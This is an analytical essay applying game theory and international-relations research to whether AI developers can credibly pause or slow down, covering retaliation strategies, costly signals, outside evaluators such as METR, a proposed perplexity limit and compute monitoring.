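Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends restraint for good. Tit-for-tat is milder because it starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's previous move, so if a rival returns to restraint, the first mover does the same in the next round.

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the first against a field of 14 entries and the second against 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen that mostly behaved like tit-for-tat but had ways to escape cycles of retaliation. Knight and colleagues found that the original field had been especially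 favourable to tit-for-tat, so its victories are weaker evidence that it is the best strategy in general.

Real competitors also make mistakes. Suppose two developers play tit-for-tat with the payoffs above, and one races by accident, perhaps because a team starts a training run without permission. In the next quarter, the other races in retaliation, while the first copies its rival's earlier restraint. They then swap roles every quarter, so each alternates between 52 and 18 and averages 35 instead of 48. A second mistake may end the cycle or leave both racing. If each developer errs at random, however rarely, the two eventually spend only a quarter of their time in mutual restraint and average 37 each.

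*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) describes a noisy computer tournament in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Generous strategies, which cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber also found that successful players in a noisy laboratory game did not retaliate against a first defection.

A generous first mover might ignore one offence in three at random. An accidental race then leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. Against a rival that always races, the first mover averages 26 a quarter, slightly less than the 30 it would get by retaliating every time. But that rival averages only 37, compared with the 48 it would get from restraint. With these payoffs, a first mover could forgive up to about 80% of offences before a patient rival would gain by racing all the time.

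Another remedy is contrition, in which a player that raced by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and mutual restraint then resumes. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

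Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the player at fault can recognise. Contrition helps less when one developer misreads the other. If a rival mistakes a company's ordinary product launch for a broken promise, the company has nothing to be contrite about and will see the retaliation as unprovoked. Generosity works in both cases, which matters when rivals have to infer one another's pace from limited evidence.

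### Near and distant prizes

Retaliation has less effect when the race is short. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race lasting a given number of rounds. In each round, developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move faster, but a setback may wipe out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and others play tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying their rival. Strategies spread through a population of 100 because developers tend to imitate those that earn more.

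In the short version of the model, the prize is worth 100 a round and the market 4. Unsafe developers move at 1.5 times the safe speed. If the chance of a setback is 60%, two safe developers each expect 50 a round from the prize, and two unsafe ones each expect 30. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 60, so unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. The conditional player cannot prevent this because it falls behind in the first round and then only matches its rival's speed, which is too late to win.

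With these numbers, developers are better off if they all develop safely when the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe development spreads only above 78%. Adding conditional players changes neither threshold. More competitors widen the gap between the thresholds, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who ignores safety and wins.

Retaliation works when the prize is a million rounds away, because market earnings then matter more than finishing first. If nobody outside the race detects unsafe work, the payoff formula implies that conditional safety has an advantage over unsafe development once the chance of a setback exceeds about 25%. For unconditional safety, the threshold is 64%. This comparison somewhat favours conditional safety, because the formula omits the losses conditional players would suffer from setbacks when they copy unsafe behaviour. Including those losses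 would raise their threshold to about 50%, still below the threshold for unconditional safety.

Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races, where developers would earn more by being less careful. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

### Adding a penalty

If a race is too short for retaliation to come in time, developers could agree on a penalty beforehand. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers who can promise to be safe before they start. The promise binds only if both make it, and the other developer or an outside institution can then slow down anyone who breaks it. Developers that refuse to promise face no penalty.

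In this model, when risk is moderate, all developers would benefit from safety, but unsafe development would otherwise spread. The most successful developers under these conditions promise to be safe, punish those that break the same promise, and race against any that refuse to make it. Developers that are safe unconditionally prevail only when the risk is higher. A first mover facing moderate risk therefore does better to offer restraint on condition that its rival agrees than to restrain itself unconditionally.

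The result depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. In the favourable case, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher slows only from 1 to 0.7 and ends up faster than the cheat. In the unfavourable case, the punisher slows by as much as the cheat and comes to a standstill, and some developers make promises they intend to break. Penalties from an outside institution have similar benefits without slowing a punisher.

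Neither version explains how a developer would get the power to slow a competitor down. Without a contract or a regulator to provide that power, the first mover can only end its own restraint, which would do little to deter a cheating rival that is already far enough ahead.

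## How does a rival tell sincere restraint from a ruse or from weakness?

In most of the models so far, each developer knows what the other wants and what it can do. In practice, a rival may see only that a competitor has paused. The competitor may sincerely fear the danger, it may want its rivals to relax while it prepares to race, or it may be stuck and presenting a failure as a choice. Game theorists call such a hidden motive or strength the actor's type.

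### Fear and ambition

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of rivalry between states. In the spiral model, both sides are afraid. Each arms to protect itself, and the other takes this as a sign of hostility and arms in turn. A concession can calm such an opponent by reducing its fear. In the deterrence model, the opponent is ambitious and looks for weakness, so a concession encourages it to demand more.

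The two models recommend opposite policies, and either can backfire if a state misjudges its opponent. A developer that pauses runs the same risk, because a competitor that races out of fear of coming second may be relieved to slow down, but one that wants the whole market will use the pause to take it.

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for the problem that what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. The resulting arms spirals depend on uncertainty, because two states that knew each other to be peaceful would have no reason to arm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, conclude that misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation if they are public and to conflict if they are private.

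### How big the first step should be

A frightened rival that would like to slow down still has to decide whether to trust the first mover. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that the first mover can earn trust with a costly signal, an act that an insincere actor would find too risky to copy. This works if trustworthy actors will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

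Kydd developed the argument in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with simple payoffs. Applied to two AI developers, they look like this:

| Outcome | Payoff to a sincere developer | Payoff to an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other restrains | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It restrains while the other races | −1 | −1 |

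A sincere developer has stag hunt preferences, and an opportunist has prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each developer knows its own type but not the other's. They choose at the same time, see what the other did, then choose again. The first choice might be about a short pause and the second about a long one. The payoffs in the first round are α times those in the table, so α measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

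Suppose each developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere. If α is 0.5, an opportunist gains by faking restraint. It loses 0.17 on average in the first round, but a sincere competitor then trusts it and restrains in the second round, while the opportunist races. The opportunist expects 0.50 in total from faking and only 0.33 from racing at once, so a pause this small is weak evidence of sincerity.

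If α is 1, an opportunist expects 0.33 from faking restraint and 0.67 from racing at once, so it races and reveals its type. A sincere developer expects 0.67 from restraining and 0.33 from racing, so it restrains, and its competitor can trust that the restraint is sincere. But if α is 3, a sincere developer expects 0.67 from restraining and 1 from racing, so even it will not take the risk of restraining first.

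With these payoffs, and if the initial chance of sincerity, t, is below one half, restraint fully separates the two types when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

When the level of trust, t, is one third, the size of the first step, α, can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. When t is 0.1, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd is right that some first step will work however deep the distrust, because a sincere actor and an opportunist lose equally if exploited, but only the opportunist gives up a gain by not exploiting the other side. But a developer that its rivals deeply distrust has to start small and has very little room to misjudge the size of the step.

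### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

Most real signals only partly separate sincere developers from opportunists. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the first mover is sincere. Suppose also that sincere developers pause 90% of the time in this situation and opportunists pause 30% of the time. Out of 100 such developers, 36 of the 40 sincere ones would pause, as would 18 of the 60 opportunists. A developer that pauses is therefore sincere with probability 36/54, or 67%.

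If opportunists pause 80% of the time, 48 of them join the 36 sincere developers, and the probability that a developer who pauses is sincere reaches only 43%. The rival in the earlier stag hunt needed a 44% chance that the first mover would show restraint before it would slow down too. If it expects only sincere developers to keep their word, it slows down after the more informative pause but not after this one.

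Rivals can also learn from a developer's decision not to pause. When opportunists pause 30% of the time, a developer that keeps going has only a 9% chance of being sincere. When they pause 80% of the time, the chance is 25%. A pause is more informative when opportunists rarely pause, and it then puts some pressure on other developers to pause too, because a sincere developer that keeps going looks like an opportunist.

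Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. For each game, they paired players at random, assigned each a type and told them how likely the other was to be benign (the equivalent of sincere here). As the model predicts, a small cooperative first step was weaker evidence that a player was benign than a large one. Benign players accounted for fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85% at the highest (α = 2). Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

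But benign players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. At the most favorable stakes, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the figure peaked at 54%. When a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round, 43% of benign players defected. These defectors' trust also rose less when they saw the other player cooperate. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for benign players who had cooperated.

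The experiment suggests that a good signal can fail because the receiver is too pessimistic. It does not show how common such pessimism is among executives, who know their competitors and can judge them by more than one move. Yoder and Haynes note that policymakers may respond more rationally than students.

### Why reassurance may fail

Some scholars doubt that states can often find a signal of the right size. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if others can distinguish offensive from defensive capabilities and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, even aggressive states choose defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. His cases include the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War.

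Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further, arguing that great powers are always in this position and almost always compete. Yoder and Haynes call the shared objection a "Goldilocks problem". When states feel insecure, a convincing gesture is too dangerous even for a peaceful state, but when they feel secure, a hostile state can safely make it too.

Kydd answers that states can choose the size of the first step. AI developers can do this to some extent, since they can pause for two weeks or six months. Montgomery's point about telling offence from defence is harder to answer. A developer could show good faith by doing only safety research during a pause, but outsiders may be unable to tell which experiments make a model safer and which make it more capable. Anthropic creates this difficulty by exempting safety work from its 14-day wait before internal use.

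In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains why it is harder for a state to prove that it is peaceful than that it will fight. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it will carry the threat out. But a peaceful state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to others. Similarly, a developer that pauses to reassure its closest competitor also gives an advantage to every other competitor, which may deter a sincere developer from pausing.

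Rivals also find it hard to tell which concern motivates a cooperative act. Yoder argues that states with hostile aims have reason to hide which issues they care about most. A developer may likewise have several reasons to delay a training run, including a safety finding, a chip shortage and a dispute with a supplier. If it mentions only safety, a rival cannot tell how much the other reasons contributed, or whether the developer would delay another run without them.

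### When restraint looks like weakness

A rival may also suspect that the first mover has stalled, perhaps because a training run failed or money ran short. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the first mover is sincere, a 50% chance that it is an opportunist and a 20% chance that it has stalled. Suppose also that sincere developers pause 90% of the time and opportunists 10%, while stalled developers always pause because they have no choice.

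When the first mover pauses, the rival multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that type would pause: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for sincere, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for opportunist and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for stalled. Dividing by their total of 0.52 gives 52%, 10% and 38%. The pause has cut the chance of a ruse from 50% to 10%, but it has nearly doubled the chance of a stall, from 20% to 38%. A pause that required a greater sacrifice would not help the rival rule out a stall. If no opportunist would make that sacrifice, the chance of a stall would rise to 43%.

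A stall matters because a stalled developer can't retaliate. Suppose, in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, that a first mover that has not stalled would carry out its threat to race forever, while a stalled one can never race again. If the rival cannot win outright, a 38% chance of a stall raises the discount factor needed for restraint only from 0.18 to 0.30, so a reasonably patient rival would still hold back.

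If the rival has a 20% chance of winning outright in its first quarter of racing, a 20% chance of a stall raises the discount factor it needs to refrain from racing from 0.50 to 0.89. With a 38% chance of a stall, no rival is patient enough, so the pause could cause it to race. An apparent stall is therefore most likely to prompt a rival to race when a short burst of effort could decide the contest.

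The rival's response also depends on how long it expects the stall to last. If the rival thinks the first mover will recover soon, it has a reason to hurry before that happens. If it thinks the first mover has dropped out permanently, and it also fears a shared disaster, it can win at a safer pace.

To remove the doubt, the first mover needs evidence that a stalled developer could not produce. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes how Thomson's gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which is hard to fake because it takes agility. A developer could let an outside evaluator confirm that a model it is withholding outperforms its latest release. Suppose a developer that has not stalled can produce this evidence 80% of the time and a stalled one 5% of the time. The evidence would then cut the chance of a stall in the example above from 38% to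 4%.

A strong model would raise the chance that the first mover is sincere from 52% to 81%, but it would also raise the chance that the first mover is an opportunist from 10% to 15%. A strong model shows that the first mover could race, but not whether it intends to. The first mover therefore needs different kinds of evidence for its strength and its motives.

A company can show its strength through evidence other than the withheld model. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up is evidence that the company had not stalled. A record of resuming quickly after earlier pauses would also be evidence of strength. A large bank balance would be weaker evidence, because a company with plenty of money can still have a failed training run.

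### Does backing down damage a reputation?

A first mover may worry that its rivals will remember a pause as weakness and push harder next time. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether this happens to states that back down.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that rivals usually do not make this distinction. In his account, people explain an adversary's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents are pleased and conclude that it had no choice, so they do not expect it to back down again. If Mercer is right, a pause is unlikely to give a developer a lasting reputation among its rivals for either weakness or good faith, because they will attribute the pause to circumstances.

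Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied what leaders said privately in several crises and found that they judged threats by the opponent's current power and interests, paying little attention to whether the opponent had kept its word before. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, for example, repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

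Critics such as Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply that a state's reputation has much of its effect before a crisis, when other states decide whether to start a dispute. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. Backing down may have emboldened other states, but the states that backed down may also have been weak in ways that the data do not capture.

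For AI developers, the answer probably depends on how much rivals can see of a competitor's present strength. Press's argument suggests that rivals with good evidence of that strength will rely on it and give past pauses little weight. If the competitor is secretive, rivals have less other evidence, so its past pauses may count for more. It also matters whether the pause was forced. The states in these studies mostly backed down under threat, whereas a developer that pauses without being asked to has not given in to anyone.

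*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, who found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible. A pause may therefore leave a developer less able to deter rivals but better able to reassure them.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, using a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek, who built on work by James Fearon. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct affects it.

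| Signal | When the developer pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Signing a contract that imposes a fine if it starts a training run early |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Withholding a finished model and losing the sales |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Committing to pay for outside evaluators every year, whatever it builds |
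| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving a deposit that a third party returns if it completes the pause |

Tying hands burdens a sincere developer least, because it keeps its promise and so avoids the penalty for breaking it. But it is hard to find someone who will impose that penalty. A public promise works only if customers, employees or investors object when the company breaks it, and investors may be pleased to see a training run restart early. States have a similar problem. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders for breaking assurances less than for breaking threats, or not at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which Makito Takei found that public disapproval can make assurances credible.

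Sincere and insincere developers bear the same sunk costs, so these costs help a rival tell them apart only if sincere developers are more willing to bear them. Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release an early version of Claude was this kind of signal, because the company could not recover the lost months. Installment costs have the same weakness, but they are harder to dismiss as a one-time publicity stunt because the developer keeps incurring them after attention has moved on.

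Reducible costs give the developer a material reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a flaw in ordinary deposits, where the depositor can wait to get the money back and then do as it likes. A developer could in principle make a similar arrangement, though it would have to trust the host with a large part of its business.

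### Promises about future power

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to stop it from getting that AI. Such a promise concerns how a state would use AI rather than whether to build it, so it differs from a developer's pause. But both raise the question of whether a promise will hold once the actor that made it becomes stronger.

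One obstacle is the power-shift problem. In one model, an aggressive state that would gain V from dominating its rival keeps a promise of restraint only if the penalty for breaking it is at least V. If dominance is worth 1,000 to the state and the penalty in lost reputation is 100, it will promise restraint, wait until it is strong enough and then break its word. A penalty above 1,000 would make even an aggressive state keep the promise. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival could feel safe without learning which type it faced.

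In the model, sunk and installment costs do not give a state a reason to stay restrained later, because it bears them whatever it does. They also do not reveal whether the state is aggressive or restrained, because an aggressive state will bear any cost that a restrained one would. It gains more from avoiding an early attack, since it expects to dominate afterwards.

This reverses Kydd's model, in which opportunists lose more by showing restraint. Kydd's opportunist gives up an immediate chance to exploit the other side, whereas Patell and Guest's aggressive state is still too weak to exploit anyone and loses nothing by waiting. Yoder makes a similar point about rising powers. In the early 2000s, American observers could infer little from China's cooperation, because a China with hostile aims would also have cooperated while it was growing. Among AI developers, restraint by a company that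 is catching up should therefore reassure rivals less than restraint by one that could exploit its lead today.

The other obstacle is the type-shift problem, which is that a sincere actor may change. Leaders lose elections, companies replace their chief executives, and people who meant well may want more when they have more power. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts a promise today still attacks if

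p > c/H

where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c is what the rival loses by attacking and H is the harm it would suffer from domination. If H is 100 and c is 20, a chance of change above 20% is enough to undo the promise. The greater the feared harm, the smaller the chance of change that a rival will accept.

Both problems are much less serious for a short pause than for a promise never to exploit a lead in superintelligence. A rival that matches a six-week delay has to trust the first mover for six weeks, during which the first mover's leadership and relative strength will probably change little. Patell and Guest argue that even a state making the permanent promise may not need to remove all doubt. Its rivals may be unsure that AI can bring dominance at all, or may expect to catch up, so a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent an attack.

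A promise of restraint can also alarm the people it is meant to reassure. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules on AI-derived weapons could speed up the competition by suggesting that such weapons were close. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous runs the same risk, since it reveals to rivals that a model that powerful is possible.

### What happens when restraint pays

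Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for any way AI developers convey that their technology and methods benefit society. This includes statements of principle, audits and test scores, as well as conduct that a company never intended as a message. Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot observe intentions, so they should look for signals that are hard to send unless the claim is true. If a signal is easy to fake, attaching a cost to it can also make it credible, provided that honest senders can bear the cost. They may not be able to in a competitive market, where a company that spends too much on signals may lose to one that spends nothing.

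A signal can also lose its meaning over time if people reward it, because others start sending it for the reward. Rosenstock's example is a colonial British policy of paying for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If investors, customers and recruits reward developers for pausing, more opportunists will pause. If the share of opportunists that pause in the earlier example rose from 30% to 80%, a rival that saw a pause would be 43% confident that it was sincere, instead of 67%.

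The 2026 accusations that Anthropic's warnings were marketing rest on the suspicion that restraint can be a ruse. Anthropic's share price rose on the day Amodei published his essay. Whatever the company's motives were, that rise makes the suspicion more reasonable, because it gives an insincere competitor a reason to announce its own pause. Rivals should therefore judge a pause by how much the company that pauses still loses after subtracting such rewards.

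## Can rivals see whether restraint is real?

A rival can judge how much a developer gives up by pausing only if it can tell that the developer has paused. Developers reveal some kinds of restraint when they deal with customers, but rivals cannot see most of their training and research.

### What shows from outside

Competitors can easily see when a developer releases a model, what it charges and who may use it, and they can usually buy access and test the model themselves. But they cannot see which models the developer has finished and not released.

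On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on Anthropic's internal progress. They covered three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A competitor that watched only product releases could have missed the July model for about four months. METR put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, above the company's earlier figure of 1.7, because it counted these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

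The measures that Anthropic announced in November 2026 differ a good deal in how much of them a competitor can check.

| Measure | What a competitor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back general release of new models | Whether customers can use them | Whether Anthropic uses them internally |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | That Anthropic told both the public and investors about a delay | The original date, the real start date and the progress made in the meantime |
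| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | That Anthropic made the promise | When training ended, who used the model and for what |

The best outside evidence for the six-week delay is the legal risk Anthropic took in reporting it. The company told investors in its October share prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring lawsuits. Even the critic who writes Tech Trenches believes for this reason that the company moved something. But Anthropic is the only source for both dates. It also decides when its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if that work was not ready by January, the Associated Press reported. A late product launch would not show whether the delay was real, because the launch date also depends on how long training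 and testing take.

Checking the 14-day wait would require a record of every job that used the new model during those two weeks. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches points out that he does not mention anyone keeping or publishing that record.

A developer that delays a large training run can continue smaller-scale research, which makes it hard to know how much the delay slows it down. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and during a six-week wait the developer's small experiments produce a method that needs 20% less computing power. The run now takes 80 days. Even a competitor that knew the planned and actual start dates would count 42 days of restraint, but the model would be finished only 22 days late.

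Rivals probably know more than the public does, since researchers change employers and talk to former colleagues. Such rumours can reveal that a training run has started, but they are poor evidence that one has not.

### Why proof can be expensive

A developer that let its rivals inspect everything would reveal its methods to them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the same problem between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to prove its compliance with an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the country. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides keep arming even though an agreement would save them both money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. Agreements without inspection are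 risky too. After signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme.

An invented example shows how the trade-off between proving restraint and protecting secrets can prevent a pause. Suppose a rival will match the first mover's pause only if it has a 70% chance of catching any cheating, and every ten percentage points of detection reveal enough about the first mover's methods to shorten its lead by half a week. Meeting the rival's condition would then shorten the lead by three and a half weeks. If the first mover would give up at most two weeks to have the rival match, it refuses inspection and the rival keeps racing. The pause becomes possible if an intermediary can inspect everything, report only whether the pause is holding, and keep the loss to half a week.

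States worry that an inspector will show an enemy where to strike, while AI developers worry more that a competitor will copy them. Such copying could also make everyone less safe by speeding up the race. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's cuts to METR's report by saying that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

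Anthropic's cuts removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. A competitor could learn METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before, but could not check how METR had reached it.

### How embedded evaluators work

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" towards making promises about pace verifiable. They act as the intermediary in the example above, because they see a developer's secrets but publish mainly conclusions.

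In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

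This access should be enough to show whether a large training run has begun. The evaluators could also look for internal plans that mention the original November date, and ask engineers who has used a new model during its 14-day wait. Deception would be harder to catch, because the evaluators work on the company's systems and depend on its staff to explain what they find.

Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators, and the level affects how far a rival can trust a favourable report. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable report at this level is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. At the middle level, the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level, which adds employee-like access,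 according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. METR had much less freedom when it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

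On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports.

Anthropic says evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but developers have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which is a greater weakness. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place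 examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot pick its supervisor or send one away. Until companies settle and publish their commitments, such outside auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", according to Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Evaluators are not allowed to share what they learn with competitors, who have to rely on the published findings. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements and keeps its work from colleagues, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes technical barriers, such as controls that let researchers view records only from models they have permission to see.

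Developers have discussed going further by having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The second precaution would protect secrets, but nobody would then see two competitors' work from the inside at the same time. A rival needs someone who can compare both companies' work to know whether the other company's pause is comparable to its own.

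### Perplexity as a shared measure

Developers could instead publish a number that shows how capable their models are without revealing how they built them. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity for this. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit, "measured by some key metric we can track across labs", and on what developers must achieve before exceeding it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026).

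A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

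OpenAI published scores for its own models. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives them as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. These are presumably losses, the logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.69, 2.48 and less than 2.23.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. A model that predicts text better can also store it in less space, so people should be able to use a fall in perplexity, which measures prediction error, to anticipate new abilities before they know which tasks to test. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring and safety can improve. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how much of the research AI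 did. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Pachocki also listed several problems with the measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. The most serious for comparing rivals is that developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Legal contracts are easier for a model to predict than poetry, so comparing two companies' scores means little unless both models were tested on the same text.

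To have comparable perplexities, the models also have to divide the text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, which is a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It also gives the whole word a probability of 1/4, but its perplexity is only 2. Developers could avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Pachocki believes that companies can find comparable measures if they agree to be open.

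Perplexity also does not measure progress made after pretraining. Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This greatly increases what the model can do but does not lower its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within an agreed limit while its models became far more capable. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about either, so a score cannot show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

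Some of what people write is unpredictable, so a model's loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the minimum it could reach. If that minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about 21% of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would remove 40%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit.

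Even a perfect measure would need someone to check it. A developer could report the score of an older model, or train on the test text to make a weak model look strong. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed perplexity on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

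### What compute monitoring can detect

Outsiders can already estimate how much computing power a developer has. Satellite photographs show its data centres. Planning documents and power contracts indicate how much electricity those centres will use, and companies announce large chip purchases.

Rivals can use these estimates to calculate the largest training run the developer could have completed. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 58 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Half as many chips would take about 116 days. A competitor that knew a site had only 25,000 such chips could therefore rule out that a run of that size had been started and finished there in the past two months.

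Such estimates are of little use for checking a six-week delay because they do not show what the chips are doing. A developer that postpones a large run can use the same chips to serve customers or run small experiments, so its electricity use may hardly change. Large training runs can make power use rise and fall in step across thousands of chips, so a utility with detailed readings might recognise one. Competitors do not normally have those readings. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer can see how heavily the developer uses them, but would normally have to keep that information confidential.

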